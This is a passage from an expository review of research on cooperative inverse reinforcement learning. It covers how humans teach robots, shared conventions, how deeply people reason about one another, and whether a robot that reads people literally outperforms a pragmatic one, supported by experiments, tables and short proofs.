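Malik and colleagues could now study how optimal players behave in games that had been too large to solve. In a game with three ingredients and two recipes, the robot starts by preparing meat. A human who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, while one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting would gain her nothing if she were cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that she does not want soup, since she would otherwise have prepared tomatoes.

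An IRL human picks at random among the ingredients her recipe needs. If she chooses bread or meat, the robot still cannot tell which meal she wants. When Malik and colleagues varied the number of recipes, the IRL pair failed up to half the time, while the optimal pair never failed.

They also separated the two players' contributions, which the earlier experiment had not done. They trained robots to expect four different humans, then paired each robot with all four. The table shows how often each pair prepared the right meal when there were three ingredients and four recipes. "Noisy" means Boltzmann-rational.

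| Actual human | Robot expects rational teacher | Robot expects noisy teacher | Robot expects rational literal human | Robot expects noisy literal human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Noisy teacher | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Rational literal human | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Noisy literal human | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The human's behaviour mattered far more than the robot's expectations. When a rational human taught, a robot that expected a rational literal human did just as well as one that expected a teacher. When she did not teach, no robot succeeded more than 74 per cent of the time. So most of the equilibrium's benefit in this kitchen came from the human's strategy, which a robot's designer cannot program. A follow-up with ten kinds of human, some of whom liked waiting for its own sake, showed the same pattern. Malik and colleagues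 had only a small pilot study on whether real people teach this way.

### Knowing what the robot believes

To teach well, the human also has to know what the robot currently believes. Fisac and colleagues assume that she can compute its belief or infer it from its behaviour, and they treat her errors as part of the random noise in her choices. But real errors need not be random, because someone who misjudges the robot's belief will keep making the same mistake until something corrects her.

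In the button example, suppose an earlier misunderstanding has left the robot 99.9 per cent sure that the human wants the blue object, while she thinks it has no idea. She wants the red object, so she presses the red button once. If the robot expects her to press the matching button 99.3 per cent of the time, it is still 87 per cent sure she wants blue, and it fetches the blue object. A second press would have changed its mind, but she had no reason to think she needed one.

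### Which equilibrium?

The planner's solution for the buttons started from a guess that the human pressed the matching one 60 per cent of the time. If the guess had been 40 per cent, the human would have ended up pressing red for the blue object 99.3 per cent of the time, and the robot would have interpreted her presses perfectly. In a third solution, she presses at random and the robot ignores the buttons. Fisac and colleagues point out that matching and crossed colours are equally valid. But if the human uses one and the robot the other, they succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, which is much worse than if the robot ignored the buttons.

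A choice like this is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a regularity that sustains itself and settles a coordination problem with several possible answers. The kitchen problem also has several answers. In the plan worked through above, a human who wants a sandwich can start with bread or with nothing. The robot could also prepare meat and then bread whatever she does, leaving her to make either two units of tomatoes or one of bread.

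Fisac and colleagues expected people to settle such questions using focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for options that stand out to everyone involved. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that the literal human can provide a focal point, since both players can work out what she would do and build on that. This works when actions also do part of the task, as preparing tomatoes does, but not for the buttons, which do nothing by themselves. A literal human would press either button at random, so the players need some other reason to match the colours.

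Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people find natural, so they might share our focal points. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each player tried to pick the same answer as an unseen partner. When told to coordinate, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they leaned towards options in the middle. More reasoning did not help. One model wrote longer and longer justifications and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised the models to the human level or above. But the main score measures how often players of the same kind agree with each other, so models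 can score well by agreeing on options no person would choose.

Programs that learn by practising with copies of themselves have a worse problem, because nothing pushes them towards a convention that anyone else would use. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for getting separately developed programs to cooperate. On one layout of a simulated cooking game, programs trained this way scored 154 with their own copies and −55 with programs from other training runs. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote its policies as code and was instructed to work well with unknown partners, scored 138 and 137 respectively.

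Chirra and colleagues also tested what happens when players agree on conventions beforehand, using the card game Hanabi. Each player sees the others' cards but not their own, and can tell others about their hands only through a limited number of hints. Policies written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.9 out of 25 when paired with a bot that follows a set of conventions popular among human players. When the model was given a few pages describing those conventions, its policies scored 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The partners were bots, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective cooperation with people.

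People depend on such understandings. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated how often people's plays in Hanabi should have failed if they had used only the literal content of hints and the cards they could see. Human pairs failed 26 percentage points less often than that. People paired with AI partners failed 16 points less often on average. With a partner that chose hints without reasoning about intent, the difference was only 6 points, and 34 per cent of people's plays failed. With the better of two partners that did reason about intent, the difference was 24 points, and 14 per cent failed. The gap shows that a partner's choices conveyed more than their literal content, though it does not prove that the two players shared a convention.

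### Showing the convention

A robot could also pick a convention and teach it to the human. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, tried this with a robot arm. People steer the arm with a joystick while the robot works out which object they want and helps them reach it. If a notepad and a marker lie side by side, pointing straight at the notepad is ambiguous. Pointing to the side of the notepad away from the marker is much clearer, but a new user does not know that.

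Their robot first infers the most likely object. It then makes the movement that would have signaled that object most clearly, as long as this gives up no more than a set amount of progress on the task. A user who copies the movement next time will be using the robot's convention. In theory, the number of wrong inputs grows at least logarithmically with the number of attempts if users find the convention by trial and error, but its expected value stays below a fixed limit if they copy the robot.

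The study divided 27 people into three groups. One group worked with this robot, another had written instructions, and the third had to learn by trial and error. The first group was the most likely to finish the task with fewer inputs than average. Its advantage over the group with written instructions was clear when the objects were close together and when the convention was deliberately odd, with small side-to-side movements for a drawer and larger ones for a soup can. Eight of its nine members adapted within one or two attempts. The ninth kept pushing against the robot to cancel its movements.

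What people learned did not carry over to a new arrangement of objects, where the robot's confidence in the right object rose by only 2 to 4 per cent in each group. However, the robot gave no help in that part of the study, so people had little reason to exaggerate. A convention is of limited use in a home if people have to relearn it for each new arrangement.

### Can two strangers converge?

Players without a convention fixed in advance might still learn one by playing long enough. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues achieve this up to the 63 per cent mark, but only in separate one-step rounds and when the robot sees the reward. A more general result covers long games whose rules the players do not know.

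Solving the whole loop at once raises what game theorists call the grain of truth problem. A player who uses Bayes' rule can learn to predict a partner only if she gives positive probability to the partner's actual strategy. But that strategy is a best response to the partner's beliefs about her. The players therefore need a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about the strategies in that set. For decades, researchers knew only small sets with this property.

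Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a large set of this kind in 2016. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues give a fuller version in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). Their construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will do, even if the program consults the oracle. The oracle can answer at random when a definite answer would contradict itself. The resulting set includes every strategy a computer could follow.

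The players then use Thompson sampling. Each player draws one hypothesis about the world and the other players, with probability equal to the player's current belief in that hypothesis, acts for a while as though it were true, and then draws again. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any small ε, the probability that a player is within ε of a best response tends to 1. When every player is within ε of a best response, they are in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy.

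CIRL does not quite fit this theorem, because the robot never sees the reward. It can maximize the reward it expects under its belief about the goal, but that belief might stay wrong. Two further assumptions close the gap:

- The human is asymptotically optimal, which means that the difference between what she earns and the most she could earn shrinks to zero on average, in every environment in the set.
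- The robot is teachable. If its estimate of how well some policy serves her keeps being wrong by more than ε, then she keeps losing more than ε by not correcting it.

Together, the assumptions imply that the robot's estimates become accurate, since a lasting error would cause the human a lasting loss, which the first assumption rules out. Thompson sampling brings the robot's policy close to the best one under its own estimates. Once those estimates are accurate, that policy is also close to the best one under the true reward.

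The result depends mainly on the teachability assumption. This requires that the human always has some way to correct the robot, that the robot changes its behaviour in response, and that this happens soon enough to be worth her effort. The robot that ignores the buttons violates the assumption. If she wants the red object and it always fetches the blue one, it may go on estimating its chance of success at one half when the true value is zero, and she cannot correct it because neither button has any effect.

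The first assumption is also far beyond any real person, who would have to learn to act almost perfectly in every environment that a program with access to the oracle could produce. The oracle is impractical too, because a computer can approximate it ever more closely but can never determine how close it has come. Both players also have to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues describe as selecting a fixed point that everyone knows, so some agreement exists before the game begins. Even then, the players may settle on an equilibrium that is worse for both than another one, and the theorem sets no limit on how long they take to reach an equilibrium.

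## How many levels do people use?

A pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium requires a human who teaches. Experiments suggest that many people teach when they know someone is learning from them, much as the pedagogic human H1 does. The evidence for deeper reasoning is weaker, partly because different depths often lead to the same choice.

### Showing a task

Ho and colleagues compared people doing a task with people who were also showing it to someone. Sixty people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, moved a marker across a grid to a yellow goal tile. The analysis excluded two of them because of missing data. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe, worth 0 points, or dangerous, worth −2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Everyone practised with all eight.

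The participants then split into two groups. Both groups knew which colours were safe and earned points for reaching the goal. The "Do" group simply played. The "Show" group also knew that another person, the learner, would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that the learner's points would count towards their own bonus. They therefore gained from the learner's success, like the human in a CIRL game.

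People in the Do group took efficient routes. Those in the Show group wandered through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and stepped back and forth where two safe colours met.

| Average per participant | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
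| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

A standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards better from the Show group. But the two groups won about the same number of points, because an extra step onto a safe tile didn't lose any. The experiment therefore shows that people will teach when it doesn't lower their reward, but not how much reward they would give up to do it.

A later paper, *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), tested how people teach when teaching can lose them points. In one of its experiments, 80 people played on a grid with green "jumper" tiles. Stepping off a strong jumper carried the player two squares three times in four, and stepping off a weak one did so one time in four. Players lost 10 points for landing on a red tile. The Show group had to convey to a partner whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and won or lost 50 points depending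 on the partner's answer.

A teacher has two ways to show that the jumpers are strong. She can jump repeatedly over safe ground, so that the partner can count how often it works. Or she can try to jump over a red tile, which makes sense only if she expects to clear it. The second signal works even if the jump fails, but only if the partner considers what she was trying to do, as the literal robot R0 would. Simulated teachers who assumed that the partner could only count outcomes jumped more than people who weren't teaching, but took no more risks. Real teachers jumped more and also took more risks. This is the best evidence that people plan around another mind's inferences rather than just supplying it with data.

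The same paper tested whether observers interpret demonstrations as teaching, as the pragmatic robot R1 would. New participants watched 464 recordings from the coloured-tile game, which Milli and Dragan also used to compare literal and pragmatic robots. Watching a Show recording instead of a Do recording raised the odds of judging a colour correctly by about 50 per cent. Knowing that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised them by only 14 per cent. In the jumper game, with 320 observers, that knowledge made no difference, though the game had just two possible answers, which left little room for improvement. People seem to be better at teaching than at using the knowledge that they are being taught.

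However, young children can be sensitive to that fact. In a study by Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman that Ho and colleagues reanalysed, an experimenter put a block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds who first heard him say "Look, watch this" then spent longer trying to make other blocks attract paperclips than those who saw him do it silently or apparently by accident. Three-year-olds did not show this difference. A model of an observer who expects to be taught predicts the older children's behaviour, but a learned habit of taking things seriously when an adult says "look" would also produce it.

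### Depth in reference games

Reference games such as the one with the three faces measure depth more directly, because each extra round of RSA reasoning predicts different answers. Vogel and colleagues ran such a game online in 2014. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared people's answers with those of the RSA listener at each depth, and found that the fit improved over the first few rounds and then got worse. The best-fitting version stopped at depth 1, with α = 0.9, and correlated with the human answers at 0.98.

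They also tried a variant based on rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory on how much accuracy is lost when a message is compressed. Its speaker favours words that she already uses often, whatever she means. The variant fitted best at depth 5 and α = 1.2, with a correlation of 0.97. The same answers therefore suggest one round of reasoning under one model and five under the other. Each round also has less effect in the variant. If α is exactly 1, nothing changes after the first round, so at 1.2 each further round changes the listener's interpretation only a little.

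Depth is hard to determine even within RSA, because different combinations of depth and α can give similar predictions. After hearing "glasses", a listener who reasons for one round about a speaker with α = 2 gives the middle face a probability of 0.71, while one who reasons for two rounds with α = 1 gives it 0.69. The word "mustache" separates them slightly better, with the first listener giving the face with only a mustache a probability of 0.67 and the second giving it 0.74. High correlations are also easy to get in such a small game, because three words and three faces make only nine probabilities, and five of those follow from the dictionary alone.

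Averages can also hide large differences between people. If half the listeners guess between two faces and the other half always choose correctly, the average is 75 per cent correct, the same as if every listener were right 75 per cent of the time. In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) therefore gave each person many trials, some of which needed a simple inference and some a complex one.

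The faces can illustrate both. Suppose a speaker picks at random from the words that are true. For the face with only a mustache, she always says "mustache", but for the face with glasses and a mustache she says it half the time. A listener who expects such a speaker should take "mustache" to mean the first face two times in three. This is a simple inference, because the speaker he imagines doesn't think about him. He can't interpret "glasses" this way, since both faces with glasses have two true words. To choose between them, he needs the argument about the hat, in which the speaker thinks about her listener. This complex inference takes one more level of recursion.

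*The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (2026) summarises the results for Franke and Degen's 51 listeners. Each listener completed 66 trials, including 12 simple and 12 complex ones. They chose the right object in 77 per cent of the simple trials and 57 per cent of the complex ones. Individuals were fairly consistent within each kind of trial, either scoring close to chance or choosing correctly at least 75 per cent of the time. Some were at chance on both kinds, some succeeded only on the simple trials, and some succeeded on both.

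Franke and Degen found that a model with a mixture of depths predicted the data better than one that gave everyone the same depth, especially for listeners. In a talk on this work, Franke (2015) said the uniform model predicted participants' behavior very poorly. A robot that assumes everyone reasons to the average depth could therefore be wrong about most of its users.

People may also reason less deeply when they play only once. According to *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, listeners new to a reference game show no robust tendency to make the complex inference. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues report in *Reevaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Web-based Language Games* that results match RSA closely in some studies, but that in others people rarely go beyond the literal meanings of words.

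Scores can also misrepresent how people reason. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* (2023) warns that people can reach the right answer without the reasoning the experimenter had in mind. People can also reason about the task and still score badly. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026) asked participants to explain their choices, and some said they had taken "red" to mean the one object that wasn't red, because it was the odd one out. These people never chose the target, but their strategy was at least as sophisticated as guessing. Mayn, whose doctoral dissertation also used reference games, found that logical reasoning and theory of mind predicted performance but working memory did not. Limited memory is therefore a doubtful explanation for why people stop after so few levels, even if it matters at the fourth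 level of nesting and beyond.

### Guessing what a partner will do

Economists have studied depth of reasoning in games where the players cannot talk. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong (2004), "step 0" players choose at random. Everyone else plays a best response to a mixture of players who think fewer steps. An average of about 1.5 steps fitted the data from many games. These steps don't correspond exactly to CIRL's levels, because H0, unlike a step 0 player, acts for a goal.

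How deeply people reason also depends on their opponent. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) cites earlier work showing that people usually think about what another player believes or wants, but not about what that player thinks of them. In competitive games, they go a level deeper when they notice that a clever opponent is doing so. Reasoning at even deeper levels brings diminishing returns.

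In competitive games, a player can win by thinking one step further than the opponent, but a human and a robot who share a reward need their choices to match. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, tested 802 people on a game that also requires matching choices. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time and must choose between the canteen and the office. Meeting in the canteen costs them very little, and both going to the office costs slightly more. If they choose differently, or go to the canteen at 9:00 or later, they can lose up to $9.21 of a $10 bonus.

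Someone who arrives at 8:50 cannot safely choose the canteen, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00 and have to go to the office. This makes 8:40 unsafe as well, since the colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and reasoned the same way. The same argument applies to each earlier time back to 8:10. The only safe strategy is for both players to always go to the office, which would leave each with $9.80 after ten rounds.

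Hardly anyone played this way. The 680 online participants kept $2.36 on average, and only 14 per cent of pairs finished ten rounds with any money left. The other 122 participants, students on artificial intelligence courses, did only slightly better. People went to the canteen about 90 per cent of the time at 8:40 and about half the time at 8:50, and barely changed their behaviour over the rounds.

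These choices don't prove that people reasoned only a few steps, because someone who understood the whole argument but expected others to go to the canteen at 8:40 should also go there at 8:30. A question that Bolander and colleagues asked afterwards is better evidence, because it removes any doubt about the partner: if the two of you could have agreed beforehand, from what time would the canteen be safe? Fewer than 4 per cent correctly answered that there is no such time. About three quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50. Bolander and colleagues conclude that people stop after one or two iterations, or possibly three.

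CIRL is easier than the canteen game in one respect, because both players see the same events. The canteen game shows how people handle a long chain of "she knows that I know", whereas the regress in CIRL is about why each player chose an action.

### People and robots

Experiments with robots have been smaller or less direct. Brooks and Szafir had 102 online participants steer a character past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased them. Participants learned beforehand how the robot would behave and had to pass a test on it. Their moves gave noisy evidence of which kind of robot they thought they were facing. A robot could use such evidence to form a second-order mental model, a model of what a person believes about the robot. But participants only had to predict where the robot would go. They had no reason to consider what it might conclude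 about them, so the study doesn't show that people plan around a robot's beliefs.

The pilot study by Malik and colleagues came closer. Twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, prepared meals with two virtual robots. One had learned to expect a teacher, and the other used IRL. The game had three ingredients, between two and five recipes, and two steps, so nobody could finish a meal without the robot's help. The robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the one that expected teaching did significantly better with five. Its advantage across all the games was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), but ten of the twelve people preferred it.

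Each person played once with each robot for each number of recipes, so the result for five recipes rests on 12 attempts per robot. Malik and colleagues also told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer", and these labels may have influenced the ratings. Even so, many participants said they behaved much the same way with both. One said she picked ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. H1 might do the same, but a person could also follow this as a simple rule without thinking about either robot.

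More recent systems reduce the need to guess what a robot has understood. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system by demonstrating an activity while describing it, and the system explained what it had learned in the same form. Eighteen found the system easy to correct. Most had time for only one round of corrections, yet its programs became 17 per cent more complete on average. They also became 7 per cent more correct, though this gain was not statistically significant.

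A robot can also guide its teacher. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) describes a study in which 26 people taught a robot before, during and after a phase in which it guided them. Neither study measured recursion depth, but someone who can see what a robot has learned, or which demonstration it needs next, has less reason to work out what it will infer.

### Recursion, rules of thumb and shared context

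People might teach well because they reason one level deep about the learner. They might instead follow simple rules that usually give the same result, such as exaggerating whatever matters. Or they might rely on what they and the learner can both see and already know, which leaves little to work out.

Some of the behaviour looks like rule-following. In another of Ho and colleagues' 2016 experiments, 59 people moved to one of three goals, and those in the Show group more often took routes that ruled out the other two. But the Show group also swerved more on the way to one goal for which the model predicted no difference between the groups. Blokpoel and colleagues discuss an earlier version of their token game, in which adults paused longer on the target square when they believed their partner was a child. The difference faded over time because the same person was playing both partners equally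 well. The adults may have been taking their partner's perspective, but they could also have been following a rule of starting with a longer pause for children and shortening it when the partner succeeds.

The risky jumps are harder to explain as a general habit of exaggeration, since they lost points and helped only if the partner interpreted them as a sign of what the teacher expected. The senders in Blokpoel and colleagues' experiment also adapted to the receiver's particular mistake. Together, these results suggest that people actually reason about a partner to at least one level in small games where they have a reason to make the effort.

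When people seem skilled at anticipating a listener, part of the reason may be that both are looking at the same scene. *Show or Tell?* (2020) had people teach each other when the teacher and learner did not see the same things. This harmed verbal explanations more than demonstrations, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

People may also not use a fixed number of levels. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, propose that two things limit how deeply a person reasons about someone else: the person's own sophistication, and how sophisticated they think the other is. A further level is not worthwhile if it is expected to add too little. If they are right, the same person might reason less deeply about a robot vacuum cleaner than about a colleague, and measurements of how deeply people reason about each other would be a poor guide to how deeply they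 reason about machines.

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing only what the robot assumes. Suppose some teachers know that the robot treats every pause as a warning, while others know that it treats a pause as a sign of safety. Teachers who reason about the robot's inferences should change where they pause from the first demonstration, while those who follow a habit should change only after seeing the robot make mistakes. Hiding part of the scene from the robot, and telling the teacher it is hidden, would test how much the teaching depends on shared context.

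Telling H1 apart from deeper levels is harder. In Milli and Dragan's lawn example, H1 walks on the permitted grass three times in four, while H2, who reasons about the pragmatic robot, does so five times in six. An experiment would need about 370 independent choices from each type to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Smaller studies would need tasks in which the two levels act clearly differently.

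## Is it safer for the robot to read people literally?

A designer rarely knows whether a robot's users will teach it or just do the task, so the robot may have the wrong model of them. A pragmatic robot may see a lesson where a literal human intended none, and a literal robot may miss part of what a pedagogic human is trying to convey. Milli and Dragan compared these two mistakes and proved that a literal robot with a pedagogic human always earns at least as much reward as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. They also found that the literal robot did at least as well as the pragmatic one on demonstrations from real people who were trying to teach, which the theorem does not predict.

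### Three inequalities

Let U(H, R) be the expected payoff when the human follows policy H and the robot follows policy R. The payoff can be the reward, as in CIRL, or the accuracy of the robot's inference. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- Each robot plays a best response to the human it assumes.
- Each human does at least as well with the robot she has in mind as the human one level below her would do with that robot.

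Milli and Dragan call the human's step an "improving response". This allows for a good deal of irrationality, because she can fall far short of the best policy as long as she does no worse than the human below her. The assumptions give the ranking

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R1 is a best response to H1, so U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0).
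2. H1 is an improving response to R0, so U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0).
3. R0 is a best response to H0, so U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

The ranking holds in every game where the players share a payoff, and for any two neighbouring levels, not just 0 and 1.

### Payoffs on the lawn

Milli and Dragan illustrate the two mistakes with the lawn example, in which a pedagogic human always walks on the grass when it is allowed. If the human walks on the pavement, R1 becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, which is too strong a conclusion if the human is literal. R0 still assigns a 1/3 probability to the grass being allowed, which is too weak a conclusion if the human is pedagogic.

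To compare the harm, suppose the robot then has an errand on the far side of the lawn. Crossing the grass earns 1 if it is allowed and loses 1 if it is forbidden, and going round by the pavement earns 0. The robot can also ask first, which loses 0.2, and then take the right route. Both robots cross if they saw the human on the grass. If they saw her on the pavement, R1 goes round and R0 asks, because a 1/3 chance of earning 1 is worth more than the 0.2 it loses by asking. If the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, the four pairs earn the following.

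| Pair | Grass allowed | Grass forbidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 and R1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| H1 and R0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.40 |
| H0 and R0 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.35 |
| H0 and R1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

### Which robot to build

The ranking supports the literal robot if the designer cares only about the worst case. R0 earns at least U(H0, R0) with either human, while R1 may earn only U(H0, R1).

But the designer chooses the robot, not the human, and part of the gap between the two mismatched pairs comes from the human, since a pedagogic human also helps a literal robot. The useful comparison is between two robots that work with the same people. If a fraction p of users are pedagogic, the literal robot earns more on average only when

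(1 − p) · [U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1)] > p · [U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0)]

The left side is what R0 gains with literal users, and the right side is what it loses with pedagogic ones. According to the theorem, neither bracket is negative, but either can be larger. On the lawn both are 0.1, so the literal robot is better when fewer than half of the users teach. That threshold would be 78 per cent if the penalty for asking were 0.1, and 14 per cent if it were 0.3. The ranking of the four pairs is the same in all three cases.

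In the larger kitchen game that Malik and colleagues tested, when the humans were noisy, the literal robot gained 7 percentage points with literal users and lost 22 with teachers. It is therefore the better choice only if fewer than about a quarter of users teach. With perfectly rational humans, it had no advantage.

A designer who knows p can build a robot that treats each action as coming from a pedagogic human with probability p and from a literal one otherwise, and plays a best response to that mixture. On average, this robot will earn at least as much as R0 or R1. In the lawn example, if the human walks on the pavement, the robot believes with probability (1 − p)/(3 − p) that the grass is allowed, and it asks whenever that probability exceeds the penalty for asking.

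The theorem's second assumption can also fail. Someone who tries to teach but makes very noisy choices may do worse than someone who isn't trying to teach, just as the RSA speaker with α = 0.5 became harder to understand with each round. The theorem applies only to people who behave exactly like H0 or H1, and real people may not.

### Sixty people on a grid

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations from the coloured-tile game, in which 60 people either just played or also showed a learner which colours were safe. Each robot watched a demonstration and picked the most probable of the eight reward functions. R1 assumed that at each step a teacher earns the game's reward plus a bonus proportional to how much the step raises R0's belief in the true reward function. R1 used the parameters that Ho and colleagues had found to match human demonstrations best.

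As the theorem predicts, R1 did significantly worse with the people who were simply playing than R0 did with the people who were teaching. But R0 was also slightly more accurate than R1 with the teachers. Though not statistically significant, this difference is surprising, because R1 should do better when its model of the teacher is right, and it did do better when Milli and Dragan replaced the real teachers with simulated ones. Taken at face value, the results favour the literal robot whatever the value of p.

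Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group were not really teaching, so they checked which model fitted each person better. The literal model fitted 89.7 per cent of those simply playing, but the pedagogic model fitted only 70.0 per cent of those asked to teach. When they simulated a group in which 70 per cent of people taught and the rest were literal, R1's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while R0's hardly changed.

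People might also teach at some moments and not at others. In another simulation, each action came from the pedagogic policy with a fixed probability and from the literal policy otherwise. A probability of 0.5 fitted the teaching group best, and with it R1 was 97 per cent accurate. But people differed a lot, and many used the pedagogic policy almost always or almost never. When the simulation used a separate probability for each person, R1's accuracy fell back to 90 per cent.

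This explains only part of the result. Even at 90 per cent, R1 would have beaten R0. Milli and Dragan conclude that people depart from the model in other, unknown ways that hurt R1 more than R0.

One possible clue is their finding that a mixture with just 1 per cent of the other policy predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than either pure policy did. This can happen when a pure policy gives almost no probability to some of a person's moves. The mixture gives every move at least a hundredth of the probability that the other policy gives it, so a single odd move no longer ruins the fit. A robot that relies on a pure policy to infer the goal can wrongly rule out the true one if the person makes a single move that has almost no probability under that policy and goal.

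### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot by giving it the mixture, which fits people better, but the robot did no better. They point out that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want. The predictive likelihood is the product of the probabilities that a model gives to each observed action, given the true goal, while the inferential likelihood is the product of the probabilities that it gives to each true goal, given the action.

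Their example has two goals, which both models treat as equally likely beforehand, three possible actions and nine observations.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times observed with goal 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times observed with goal 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model A, goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model A, goal 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B, goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model B, goal 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

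Model A predicts better. Its predictive likelihood is (2/3)<sup>6</sup> × (1/3)<sup>3</sup>, four times model B's (2/3)<sup>4</sup> × (1/3)<sup>5</sup>.

For inference, only the three observations of action 2 matter, because actions 1 and 3 reveal the goal with certainty under both models. After action 2, model A gives each goal a probability of 1/2, so its inferential likelihood is (1/2)<sup>3</sup> = 1/8 = 0.125. Model B gives goal 1 a probability of 1/3 and goal 2 a probability of 2/3. Goal 1 was the true goal once and goal 2 twice, so model B's inferential likelihood is (1/3) × (2/3)<sup>2</sup> = 4/27 ≈ 0.148. The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would give 0.099 and reverse the conclusion, but the exponent should be 2 because goal 2 was the true goal in only two of the three observations.

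Model A loses, despite matching the observed frequencies exactly, because its prior is wrong. Both models start from even odds, but goal 2 accounts for six of the nine observations, and model B's mistake about action 2 happens to compensate for the wrong prior. With a prior of 1/3 for goal 1 and 2/3 for goal 2, model A would score 0.148 and model B 0.128. More generally, no model infers goals better on average, by this logarithmic measure, than one that has both the behaviour and the prior exactly right.

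An imperfect model, though, can be better than another at predicting what a person does and worse at inferring what she wants, even with the right prior. Suppose a cook reaches for the tomatoes first 75 per cent of the time when she wants soup and 25 per cent of the time when she wants a sandwich, and the two meals are equally likely. Whatever she wants, she uses her right hand 95 per cent of the time. One model has the right probabilities for her choice of hand but treats whether she reaches for the tomatoes first as a coin toss. A second has the right probabilities for the tomatoes but treats her choice of hand as a coin toss. The first model predicts better, giving what she does a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 0.41, against 0.28 for the second. But it provides no information about which meal she wants, which the second model identifies correctly 75 per cent of the time.

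A designer could instead choose the human model with the highest inferential likelihood. Milli and Dragan note that this is harder to optimise, because Bayes' rule requires a sum over all possible goals. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the mapping from behaviour to reward directly, using tasks where the reward is already known.

### How far the result reaches

The evidence against the pragmatic robot comes from one task and one model of teaching. The participants believed they were teaching another person, and might have taught a robot differently. They also could not see and correct a robot's mistakes. The results count only the robot's best guess and not its confidence, so they do not measure the overconfidence described in the lawn example. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also object that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model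 of them is inaccurate.

Another reply is that R1 may be fragile because it stops too early, after one round of reasoning. Wang and colleagues claim that full recursion tolerates small differences between the players better than one round does. They also show that the players can correct an existing plan with little computation once they learn how their starting tables differ.

However, this result assumes that both players carry the recursion to its end, starting from slightly different tables, and a literal human never starts it. If the grass is allowed, she still walks on the pavement half the time. With the softer rule for H1 that produced beliefs of 1/3 and 1/5 earlier, R0 and R1 would keep some doubt about whether the grass is forbidden, but a fully recursive robot would have none, so further rounds make the mistake worse when the human is literal.

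### What a wrong human model does to a literal robot

Reading people literally is only relatively safe. R0 is an ordinary IRL robot that models people as noisy optimisers, and it can also go badly wrong when they don't behave that way.

Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming a Boltzmann-rational human did far more damage than the human's irrationality itself. One of their grids has a reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who plans at most four steps ahead can see only the bottom one, so she heads for it. A robot that assumes she considered both concludes that the top reward can't be much better, and acts on that conclusion when pursuing her goal.

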